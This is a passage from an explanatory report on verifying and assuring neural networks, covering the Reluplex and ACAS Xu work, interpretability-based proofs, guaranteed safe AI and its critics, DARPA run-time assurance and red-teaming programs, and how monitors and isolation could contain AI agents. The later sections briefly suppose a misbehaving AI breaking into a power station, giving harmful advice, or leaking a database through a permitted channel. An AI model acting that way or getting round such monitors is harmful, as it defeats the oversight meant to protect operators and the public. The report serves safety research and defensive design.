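Katz and colleagues tested their method on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, which tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its logic had been stored in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and that size was a concern for certified flight computers. A set of 45 small networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn.

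Each network has 300 ReLUs, while earlier tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden units. The team's program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, then corrects these mismatches one at a time. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after correcting it repeatedly. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

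The team proved that all 42 networks it tested never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. While checking another property, Reluplex found a real error in one network, whose advice differed from the lookup table for a particular input. Proving a property about distant, slower aircraft took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on four more.

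That was the state of the art in 2017. In July 2026, three tools each settled all 186 of the competition's ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds on many of them and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which Claude Code wrote in two months under the direction of two researchers, came second with 3,108. AI is therefore speeding up this kind of verification as well as proofs about ordinary code.

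The table gives a selection of the networks. "Settled" means that the winner either proved the property or found a counterexample.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | The certificate is valid in every state within set bounds | 12 of 12 |
| Filters for questions to a chatbot | 4,000 | Rewordings of a question get the right label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
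| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice meets a requirement throughout a region | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to an image do not alter its label | 123 of 200 |
| Object recognition for indoor robots | 466,000–7.4 million | A tiny camera movement does not alter the label | 99 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Tiny changes to an image do not alter its label | 160 of 200 |
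| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels do not alter the label | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. A small enough change to an image leaves most ReLU inputs on the same side of zero, so a verifier may have few cases to split even in a very large network. This probably explains much of the success in verifying VGGNet16.

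Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are harder to verify because they contain more kinds of nonlinear function. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers, yet the winner failed to solve 77 of the 200 problems. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the organizers had removed problems that a simple method could solve. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the set contains almost no false properties, so it cannot reveal whether a tool wrongly reports proofs. The judges penalized ten of ACT's answers on other problems. A language model with 70 billion parameters is also about a million times larger than these networks.

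Network verifiers' answers also have weaker backing than seL4's theorems. Isabelle/HOL checks every step of the seL4 proof with a small core program, whereas users of a network verifier generally have to trust the whole tool. Competition judges penalized 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. Requiring tools to produce proofs that others can check is still a long-term goal for the organizers.

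Rounding also complicates these proofs, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while a real network runs on rounded ones. Under earlier rules, which allowed for small rounding errors, one tool could prove a property while another produced a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules are stricter, but different software can still give different results for an input very close to the boundary. seL4 has the same kind of gap between its model of the processor and the actual chip.

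### Robust is not the same as safe

Many of the image problems ask about local robustness. By Katz and colleagues' definition, a network is δ-locally robust at an input *x* if it gives the same label to every input *x*′ for which

‖*x* − *x*′‖∞ ≤ δ.

This means no number in *x*′ differs from the matching number in *x* by more than δ. The definition is popular because it avoids the specification problem. A person labels one photograph, and the definition requires the same label for all its near copies. It also addresses a real weakness, since an attacker can often change a network's answer by altering an image very slightly.

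But a detector that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust. If the requirement also includes the correct label at *x*, that detector fails on any photograph of a pedestrian. Even then, the guarantee covers only near copies of labeled photographs, which a vehicle on the road will almost never encounter.

The robot vision problems show how small the covered region can be. They allow the camera to move by, for example, a hundredth of a millimeter in either direction. A robot traveling at one meter per second covers that distance in ten microseconds. Covering one meter of straight movement would take 50,000 such proofs, and they would apply only to that path, room, lighting and arrangement of objects.

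Of the competition's tests, the chatbot filters come closest to dealing with language. One filter should recognize when a user is asking whether the chatbot is human, because EU law requires an honest answer. A language model converts each question into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network labels the list. The researchers generated rewordings of each question and drew the smallest box that contained all their lists. The network must give the right label at every point in the box. The winner found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 cases. Some of these may be points that match no real sentence, so the requirement may be too strict. It is also too weak, because a user can always find a phrasing that falls outside every box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

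The ACAS Xu properties are better because they cover whole regions of possible encounters instead of the surroundings of a few examples, but they describe only the advice the network gives. Proving that two aircraft stay apart would also require a model of how they move when they follow that advice, which Katz and colleagues left to later work.

The safety certificates for control tasks come closest to a proof of safety. Each problem includes a model of how the system moves, the policy that controls it, and a network that marks out a set of safe states. The verifier checks that a system starting anywhere in that set can never leave it, much like the invariants of seL4. But the systems have between two and six state variables, and the proof assumes that the model of their motion is right. The winner proved the properties for six certificates and refuted them for the other six.

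### Proofs that start from an explanation

If the problem is that nobody wrote down why a network works, researchers could try to find out afterwards and base a proof on the answer. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues did this for a very small transformer in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's parameters into an algorithm that people can follow.

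The network had one layer, and its only task was to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The team trained 151 copies from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. They studied one copy and found that it gives each number a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in value, then copies the number with the most weight. For example, 50 gets about 40 times as much weight as 47.

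The team wanted to prove a lower limit on accuracy over all possible lists. One way is to run the network on all 16.8 million lists, which gives the exact accuracy but cannot scale, since there are about 10¹⁸ possible lists of ten numbers. The team therefore used what it had learned to write shorter proofs, and measured their length by the amount of arithmetic needed to check them.

| Method | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it can guarantee |
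|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the way the weights grow | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The results in the middle two rows are impressive. The second method needs about four million times less arithmetic than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The team devised 102 methods and applied them to all 151 copies, which suggests an explanation can still hold after retraining changes the parameters. But each shortcut replaces part of the network with an approximation, and the proof must then use the worst case for whatever the approximation leaves out.

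These worst cases multiply. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a follow-up, gives the general form. Let *ε*ₗ be the largest possible error after layer *l*, *K* the most by which a layer can magnify an error, and *t* the new error that each layer adds. Then

*ε*ₗ ≤ *K* *ε*ₗ₋₁ + *t*.

If *K* is 2 and *t* is 0.01, the limit is 0.01 after one layer but more than 10,000 after 20 layers, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. In practice, many of the errors would cancel out. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they cancel. If so, no short proof can use the cancellation.

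They suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases. That might work for accidents, but an attacker would look for the exceptions.

Later work has made some progress. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) aims to describe the middle layers of a small arithmetic network so well that the work of checking them grows with the sum of the number of parameters and the number of inputs, rather than their product. In another project, on a different mathematical task, a more detailed explanation gave a better guarantee for a proof of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method mainly as a way to grade explanations, which could be useful even if the guarantees stay weak.

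All these proofs required a lot of human work for each new task. The 2026 follow-up tries to automate that work with a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity in every layer of the first as a combination of a few features. In principle, a crosscoder for any model can be turned into a proof about that model. The researchers tried this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories and obtained meaningful limits for individual layers but, as they expected, not for the whole model.

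Even complete success would leave the specification problem unsolved. "The largest of four numbers" has an exact definition, but for a story-writing model, the follow-up's target is a low error in predicting a given set of texts, which measures skill and implies little about safety.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers still think that formal guarantees should be the goal for powerful AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

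They argue that because society already holds critical infrastructure to strict safety standards, and AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous if they fail, AI systems should meet standards at least as strict. In their view, above some level of capability or risk, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety. They also argue that such guarantees are feasible and that systems with them could compete with systems without them.

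The approach can avoid the problems of structure and scale because the verifier does not always have to analyze the network. It can instead check each action the AI proposes, much as the HACMS geofence did not depend on how the mission software had planned its route. The guarantee then depends mostly on the specification and the world model.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) challenges the world model that such proofs would need. Formal verification derives guarantees from a complete set of rules, but physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to one that a computer could reason with. Even if they did, a prover would also need accurate data about the starting conditions. Proving that a delivery robot will not knock anyone over in the next minute, for instance, would require knowing where everyone nearby is and what they might do. Dickson adds that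 engineers have understood these limits for decades and finds it puzzling that leading advocates of the approach have mostly dismissed them.

Some proposals would need a model of how molecules affect the human body. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares this to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The function of much of our RNA is still unknown.

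One reply is that engineers have never needed to model everything. Chip designers prove important components correct and test the whole chip by simulation. In one case, they divided the problem into manageable pieces and proved a high-precision division circuit correct in 7.5 hours of computing. Aircraft makers keep safety-critical software small and separate from the entertainment system, just as the HACMS teams kept critical software separate from camera software.

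A world model can also be wrong and still support a useful proof if its errors are on the cautious side. If the designers of the HACMS ground vehicle that hit obstacles had underestimated its braking power instead of overestimating it, the vehicle would have braked early and stopped with room to spare.

This reply is convincing for brakes, because everyone knows which assumption is cautious. It is much less convincing for a new molecule or a persuasive message, where the only certainly cautious assumption may be that any output could do harm. Under that assumption, only a system that does nothing would pass. Dickson's objection seems right for AI that gives advice or does research, but overstated for machines with a narrow job and well-understood physics.

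Defenders also answered that AI would soon make it easy to prove theorems and to translate informal requirements into logic. For software, they have been largely right about the proofs, as the results on Signal and the 123 open-source libraries show. But easier proofs don't answer Dickson's main objection, because deduction alone can't establish how well a truck brakes on wet gravel. AI could also help build better world models, but the evidence for such a model would have to come from checking its predictions in practice, which a proof checker cannot do.

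The largest public test of the idea has moved toward software. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a program on guaranteed safe AI, and originally planned to pay a dedicated team to develop the machine learning the approach would need. In November 2025, ARIA explained that the last four or five leading commercial models had exceeded expectations, and that the program's leadership had come to think it would probably not select a team (ARIA, 2025). ARIA now lists that part of the program as cancelled.

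ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program now aims to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical computer systems and the machines they control, according to its program page. In its revised plan, ARIA funds an open-source toolkit for this and cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program that would have taken an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. This work is much closer to HACMS than to a proof about a neural network.

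Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on the safety of AI itself. Anyone who built only verified tools, and no generally capable AI, would lose out to competitors who built it. The two kinds of work overlap in one respect, because verified control software would make a power station harder for a misbehaving AI to break into, though it would not stop the AI from giving the station's operators bad advice.

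## What has defense funding achieved for the assurance of learned systems?

Much of the defense-funded work has focused on keeping the surrounding system safe when a neural network gives a wrong answer, because engineers can rarely prove that the network's answers are right. DARPA's main program of this kind, Assured Autonomy, dealt with vehicles that contain learned parts. DARPA announced it in 2017, the year HACMS ended. Darren Cofer, who had led the HACMS Air Team, ran one of its projects. Collins Aerospace lists Stanford University, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute as partners.

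Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes why civil aviation rules are hard to apply to neural networks. The rules require evidence that software does what its requirements say and nothing else. For ordinary code, engineers trace each part to a requirement and test until every part has run. A network's code is mostly the same arithmetic repeated, so a few tests can run all of it without revealing much, and no line corresponds to a requirement such as "stay on the taxiway".

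### A trusted monitor around an untrusted controller

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses this rescue to introduce run-time assurance. The untrusted controller was a person, but the same system could have saved an aircraft flown by a neural network, because it responded to the aircraft's motion and not to how the pilot made decisions.

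A basic design has four parts:

- a primary controller, which does the job and which nobody has to verify;
- a monitor, which measures things like position and speed;
- a switching rule, which determines when the primary controller must lose control;
- a fallback, such as braking, which is simple enough to verify.

The switching rule has to act before anything goes wrong. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that are acceptable now from the smaller set of states from which a controller can keep the system acceptable. For the car, the smaller set contains the states in which the distance to the wall is at least the stopping distance, *v*²/(2*a*) at speed *v* and braking rate *a*.

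A real monitor also has to allow for delay, sensor error and the worst that the primary controller could do. Suppose the car is moving at 15 meters per second and can slow by 5 meters per second each second, so that it needs 22.5 meters to stop. Up to half a second may pass between one check and the moment the brakes take effect after the next. During that time the untrusted controller might accelerate by 2 meters per second each second. The car would then cover 7.75 meters and reach 16 meters per second, from which it needs 25.6 meters to stop. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 3 meters, the monitor must act once the reading falls to

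7.75 + 25.6 + 3 ≈ 36.4 meters.

If it waited until 22.5 meters, the car would hit the wall at about 10 meters per second, even with a perfect sensor.

The safety proof is by induction, like the proofs about seL4's invariants. The monitor recalculates the threshold for the car's current speed at every check. If the reading is above the threshold, the car will still be able to stop after the next check, whatever the controller does before then. Otherwise, braking overrides the controller while there is still room to stop. So a car that starts in the safe set never hits the wall, and engineers can retrain or replace the network without repeating the proof.

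But the proof assumes that the brakes work as well as expected, the wall stays where it is, and the sensor is never wrong by more than 3 meters. If the sensor overstated the distance by 10 meters, the car would hit the wall at more than 8 meters per second. Engineers can add a larger margin, but then the car brakes unnecessarily more often. Some designs reduce this disruption by changing the controller's command only as much as safety requires, instead of switching abruptly to full braking.

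Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance if a simple controller can do the job or engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. Run-time assurance adds cost, more parts that can fail and more places to attack. The researchers also say a run-time monitor should not replace all confidence in the main controller.

### TaxiNet, a network that steers an aircraft on the ground

The best-documented case from Assured Autonomy is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network for steering an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. The network takes each image from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centerline and the angle between its heading and the centerline. A conventional controller turns these two estimates into a steering angle.

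Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, looked for conditions in which TaxiNet failed. Boeing supplied the network without telling the Berkeley researchers which images it had been trained on. They later trained their own copy in the same way, and the figures below come from that copy. They ran more than 4,000 simulations of 30 seconds each, varying the time of day, the weather and the starting position (up to 8 meters from the centerline). To pass, the aircraft had to come within 1.5 meters of the centerline in 10 seconds and stay there.

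| Network | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original training images | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on images from random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on images spread evenly over the conditions | 83% | 0.6% |

TaxiNet did badly in the early morning and where another runway crossed the one under test. It also behaved erratically on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture. The erratic behavior disappeared when the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator. When they gave the controller the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimate, every failed run they repeated met the requirement. The controller was therefore sound, and the errors came from the network.

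General retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds but did not fix the failures at the runway crossing. Testing helped the team find specific faults, confirm their causes and fix some of them, but even the best version in the table missed the requirement in about one run in six.

Cofer's team instead deliberately used badly trained networks, to test whether the rest of the system could handle their errors. The team added three independent estimates of the distance from the centerline. One integrates GPS velocity, another finds the line in the camera image with conventional edge detection, and the third integrates the aircraft's measured acceleration. A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then commands the aircraft to travel at normal speed, slow down or halt, depending on where it is and where it would come to rest if told to halt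 now. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. A monitor also checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, which helps determine when the aircraft can return to normal speed.

In one demonstration, the team trained the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. In another, the team trained the network on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Both times the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

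The proofs covered only part of this design. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct. It used AGREE to check the contracts between components and Resolute to assemble the safety argument, as on the HACMS aircraft. It did not prove that the network was accurate, and the position estimates relied on algorithms that Cofer describes as "verified (or verifiable)". If every estimate were wrong in the same direction, even a correct contingency manager would let the aircraft roll off the pavement. Cofer also shows only individual runs and gives no failure rate like the one Fremont and colleagues measured over thousands of runs.

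A more basic weakness is that the design's preferred monitor uses GPS to estimate one of the two quantities that the network exists to estimate. When GPS works well, it is unclear why the aircraft needs the network for that quantity. When GPS fails, the network becomes more useful, but the monitor has to rely on edge detection, which needs visible markings, or on acceleration measurements, whose errors build up over time. The safety case is therefore weaker when the aircraft needs the network more. Cofer also questions whether engineers can build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network they guard.

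Cofer's design follows ASTM F3269, a civilian standard for keeping unmanned aircraft with complex functions within safe flight bounds. Cofer's team hopes that regulators will eventually let manufacturers update these functions without recertifying the whole aircraft. Elsewhere in the program, Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues at Vanderbilt University wanted the safety argument to keep changing while the vehicle operates, instead of ending when the design is finished (*Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*).

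### Attempts to prove the whole loop safe

Other researchers used TaxiNet to ask whether the aircraft would stay on the pavement without a monitor, which required them to analyze the camera, the network, the controller and the aircraft's motion together. They had to simplify the camera and the network, and their guarantees depend on those simplifications.

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues replaced the camera and the network, TaxiNet, with a table of probabilities. They sorted the aircraft's possible positions into five bands and its headings into three, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labeled images, and counted how often it chose each band. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, for example, TaxiNet got the heading right 67.5% of the time. A model checker used these figures to calculate the probability that the aircraft would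 leave the taxiway within a given number of steps.

They also tested a guard that rejects an image if the network's internal activity matches a pattern associated with errors. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images. On those, the network's accuracy rose from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for position, and the calculated risk of leaving the taxiway fell.

After a rejection the system takes another picture, and after ten rejections in a row it goes to a safe state. The model assumes the pictures are independent, which makes the chance of ten straight rejections 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But pictures taken moments apart show the same shadow and light. If one fails the check, the next probably will too, so the aircraft could stop far more often than the model predicts. The analysis also assumes the images in service come from the same distribution as those in the test set,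 an assumption of the kind that Cofer's morning and afternoon experiments deliberately broke.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz (not the Katz behind Reluplex), Corso and colleagues (2021) obtained a non-probabilistic guarantee, but for a much smaller network. They trained a generator to draw the runway as the camera would see it from a given position and heading, with two more inputs to vary details such as the visibility of the centerline dashes. They then joined the generator to the steering network to form a single network with four inputs, few enough for a verifier to cover every combination.

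The proof divides the possible positions and headings into small cells. For each cell *c*, the verifier finds every steering command the network might give, and the equations of motion then show which cells the aircraft could reach next. Let *F*(*c*) be 1 if *c* is off the runway. For every other cell,

*F*(*c*) = the largest *F*(*c*′) among the cells *c*′ that the aircraft could reach next.

If *F*(*c*) is 0, no sequence of steps from *c* leads off the runway. If *F*(*c*) is 1, the aircraft may still be safe, because the method overestimates where the aircraft could go. The team proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves close to the center within a few seconds.

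The guarantee holds only for images the generator can produce, and the generator was trained on one 200-meter stretch of simulated runway. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists the simplifications behind the result. The researchers reduced the color images of 200 by 360 pixels to grayscale images of 8 by 16, which cut each image from 216,000 numbers to 128. They also replaced their original generator with a smaller network that imitated it, because the original was too hard for the verifier to analyze.

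By September 2026 the methods could handle harder problems. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, studied a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. They divided its starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With grayscale images, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. With color images, they proved 4,677 cells safe, found failures in 3,498 and left 1,825 undecided.

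Their image generator also makes the guarantee easier to interpret. Its extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so an engineer can tell which conditions the proof covers. But they trained and tested the generator on simulated images, and there is no proof that it can produce every image a real camera would record.

More accurate networks were also harder to verify. In about ten hours of computing, the team verified 120 cells for a small convolutional network, an older design common in image recognition, but only 10 for a much larger network that used attention, the mechanism central to language models. The larger network's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate.

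### DARPA's other programs

Assured Autonomy combined proof, testing and run-time monitors. DARPA's other programs on trustworthy machine learning have mostly emphasized one kind of evidence:

| Program | Call for proposals | Aim | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy | 2017 | Safe vehicles with learned parts | Proof, testing and monitoring |
| GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) | 2019 | Defenses against inputs designed to fool a network | Attack tests |
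| ANSR (Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning) | 2022 | Systems that combine networks with symbolic reasoning | Reasoning and testing |
| AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quantified) | 2024 | A mathematical basis for predicting what an AI system can do | Theory and measurement |
| SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) | 2025 | A red team for military AI | Attack tests |
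| CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) | 2026 | AI whose conclusions come with proofs | Proof |

GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) mainly produced tools for testing rather than guarantees. These include Armory, an open test bed for attacks and defenses, and improvements to IBM's open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

SABER is based on the observation that researchers have mostly tested attacks on AI in simulations or under carefully controlled conditions. DARPA concludes that the risks to AI on a real battlefield remain largely unknown. SABER's program manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that nobody had fully explored how an adversary could combine different kinds of attack to cause harm.

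According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the planned targets are a ground vehicle with cameras and lidar, and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. The red team will combine conventional hacking with attacks such as those using specially designed physical objects, and the amount of information it gets about the system will vary by test. Like the red-team part of HACMS, this testing can find weaknesses but cannot prove that none remain.

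DARPA's CLARA program, which aims to build logical reasoning into the learned system itself, is closest to the other half of HACMS. DARPA's *CLARA* (2026) criticizes the common practice of attaching reasoning tools to a large language model, saying it provides only weak assurance. Grosof (2026), who manages the program, sets the target in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* that systems be "fully verifiable" while making no more errors than the best existing ones. "Fully verifiable" here means that the system can automatically prove each of its outputs and explain the proof to people who are not logicians.

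The proofs must also be quick to compute, which is difficult when the reasoning involves probabilities. Describing every possible relationship among 600 true-or-false statements takes about 2⁶⁰⁰ numbers. Treating the statements as 60 independent groups of ten reduces this to about 61,000 (60 × 2¹⁰), but the answers may be wrong if the groups are not independent.

A proof of an output also depends on the networks having read the input correctly. In one of Grosof's examples, networks read images of digits and logical rules reason about them. Suppose the rules add two digits. If the networks read a 3 and a 5, the system can prove that the sum is 8, but it cannot prove that the first image shows a 3. The same problem affects one of the military uses Grosof suggests, a rule against attacking a target that is too close to a school bus. Such a rule would be valuable, and building it into the system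 could make it harder to bypass, but it would protect only the buses that the system recognizes.

CLARA has no published results yet. DARPA (2026) moved its expected start to June 22, 2026, and Grosof's schedule allows 15 months for the first phase and nine for the second, so the final results are due around the middle of 2028. *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics) reports that participants should produce open-source software, which would let civilian developers test the approach.

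Little of this work yet covers large language models or the agents built on them. CLARA includes language models among the networks it might use, but its examples of suitable components are simpler: image networks, probabilistic rules and generalized additive models. Assured Autonomy and SABER use vehicles as test systems, which suits both run-time assurance and a military sponsor.

### What a monitor would need for a general-purpose agent

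Run-time assurance works for vehicles because engineers can measure the danger and give the vehicle a safe fallback. They can measure a car's distance from a wall and use physics to predict how it will change, and a stopped car is usually safe. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, but it can often circle in a safe area.

A similar monitor could limit some risks from an AI agent. Suppose a company lets an agent spend up to $500 a day on supplies. A monitor can add up the day's payments and refuse any that would exceed the limit. Like the braking monitor, it acts before the damage, needs no knowledge of how the agent works, and has a simple fallback. Engineers could prove it correct with the methods they use for ordinary software. But it would allow a $400 payment to a fraudulent supplier, because it checks only the amount, and fraud is harder to check for.

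Other harms, such as those caused by misleading advice, are even harder to measure in advance. No equation predicts what a reader will do with the advice, so a monitor cannot calculate how close the agent is to causing harm. A second AI could act as the monitor and judge the advice, but it would also be a learned system, with the weaknesses that made a monitor necessary.

The fallback can also cause harm. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database may leave some records in neither place. Engineers can often avoid this by keeping the old copy until the move is complete, which is a good reason to make an agent's tasks reversible. But nobody can recall an email once someone has read it, and for an agent that runs a power grid or answers emergency calls, doing nothing may be as dangerous as making a mistake.

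### What isolation can and cannot do

Verified isolation works without a measurement of how dangerous a component is. seL4's integrity theorem limits what a component can change regardless of the code it runs, so it applies to a neural network or an AI agent as well as to a camera driver. As long as the theorem's assumptions hold, an agent whose compartment has no channel to the flight controls cannot alter them, however capable it is.

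Those assumptions are harder to meet for a large AI model than for a small program. Large models run on servers with many processor cores and on accelerators, such as graphics processors, that can often write to memory directly. seL4's proofs cover a single core and assume that no device overwrites the kernel. Engineers at the German Aerospace Center are working on part of this problem. Their project, described in an abstract for the 2025 seL4 summit, lets isolated programs on seL4 share reconfigurable accelerators for machine learning in aircraft. For now, it may be more practical to run the model on ordinary servers and put verified isolation around the equipment it is allowed to control.

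Even perfect isolation does not control what passes through a permitted channel. If an agent is allowed only to read a customer database and send email, isolation can guarantee that it never changes the payroll, but not that it won't email the database to a stranger. Engineers could add a verified filter that allows messages only to existing customers, but the agent could still send one customer another's records. Allowing only a fixed set of approved messages would prevent that leak but also remove most of the reason for using an agent.

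## When does defense research serve people outside defense?

HACMS is a single program, so its success could have been luck. Economists have studied the effects of defense research across many countries and thousands of companies. They measure private research spending, patents and productivity rather than safety, so their results are only indirect evidence about safety methods.

### Does defense money attract private money?

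When a government pays for research in an industry, companies may cut their own because the public is paying for it or because the government has hired the engineers they need. Economists call this crowding out. In the opposite case, crowding in, companies do more research because public money gives them results to build on or the prospect of a large customer.

It is hard to tell which effect is larger, because governments may favor industries that are already growing. To address this, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, predicted how each industry's public funding would change if it depended only on the defense research budget. That budget changes mainly in response to wars and threats. If it jumps after an attack, aerospace gets far more of the new money than food processing, however well either industry is doing. Using industry data from OECD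 countries (mostly rich democracies) and company data from France, they found crowding in, with a 10% rise in public research funding leading to a rise of roughly 5% in private funding. Productivity grew too.

Defense research spending seems to raise private research spending slowly. In *The impact of public defence R&D spending on private R&D spending*, Kraemer, Tomasone and Calò estimate the effect of a one-time increase in defense research equal to 1% of a country's GDP. Private research spending does not clearly change at first, then peaks around the ninth year. In the EU countries they studied, the total private increase approaches 2% of GDP, more than the government spent. But this figure is an extrapolation, because 1% of GDP is far more than these countries now spend on defense research. The data also exclude the United States and Britain.

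The main contrary evidence comes from the United States. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) examined every major postwar change in the research budgets of five federal agencies. They isolated changes that were largely unexpected and unlikely to reflect the state of the economy, then tracked productivity over the next 15 years. A 1% increase in the government's accumulated stock of nondefense research eventually raised business productivity by about 0.2%, and they estimated the rate of return at between 140% and 210%. They found little sign of a lasting productivity gain from defense research. Companies spent more on their own research after defense research funding increased, but that rise later reversed.

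This doesn't show that defense research has no effect, since the defense estimates were imprecise and the benefits may take more than 15 years to appear. Both studies could also be right. Comparing industries can detect a gain in aerospace that is too small to show up in the productivity of a whole economy. It can also miss losses elsewhere, for example if aerospace hired its extra engineers away from other industries.

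These totals are a poor guide to safety methods. A dollar spent on a quieter submarine counts the same as a dollar spent on a proof assistant, and productivity statistics will barely reflect deaths prevented by a verified insulin pump. The possible reasons for the American result are more useful. Fieldhouse and Mertens point out that military research is often classified, and that defense increases mostly fund development and product improvement, while nondefense increases fund relatively more basic research. HACMS was unusual in that much of its work was open. It was also closer to research than to product improvement, at least until its last phase.

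### Asking for a product or asking for ideas

The way a military buyer words its request can matter as much as the amount it spends. The US Air Force funds research at small companies through the federal Small Business Innovation Research program. The Air Force traditionally ran competitions on narrow topics, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 it also began running open competitions, where a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need.

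*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two. Evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the available budget determined the cutoff for winning. Companies just above the cutoff are much like those just below it, so the award is probably the reason for any later difference between them. The main sample was 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won before.

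| Later outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of winning an open award |
|---|---|---|
| A defense contract outside the program | About 17% | +11.4 percentage points |
| Venture capital investment | About 7% | +12 percentage points |
| A patent | About 11% | +8.9 percentage points |

Winning a conventional award improved none of these outcomes, although conventional awards paid about $150,000 and open awards paid only $50,000. Winning one did make a company more likely to win further awards from the same program. Open competitions attracted younger companies, but that does not fully explain the difference, because open awards also helped companies that had previously applied to conventional competitions. Conventional awards also led to more patenting when their topics were less specific.

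The study is strong evidence about commercial success, which is different from public benefit. Its leading example is Anduril, which received its first government contract through an open award in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. Anduril is a success by the study's standards, but it makes military technology. Patents are also a poor measure for safety methods, which can spread faster if anyone may copy them. The study also can't show the effects of secrecy, because the program funds no classified projects.

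With those limits, the result fits the history of verified software fairly well. The Orange Book resembled a narrow topic, because it prescribed a model of secrecy and, for its top class, an approved proof tool. HACMS fell between a narrow topic and an open one. DARPA asked for vehicles that could resist remote attack and let the teams propose how to build them. The teams brought in an Australian kernel that no American agency had ordered.

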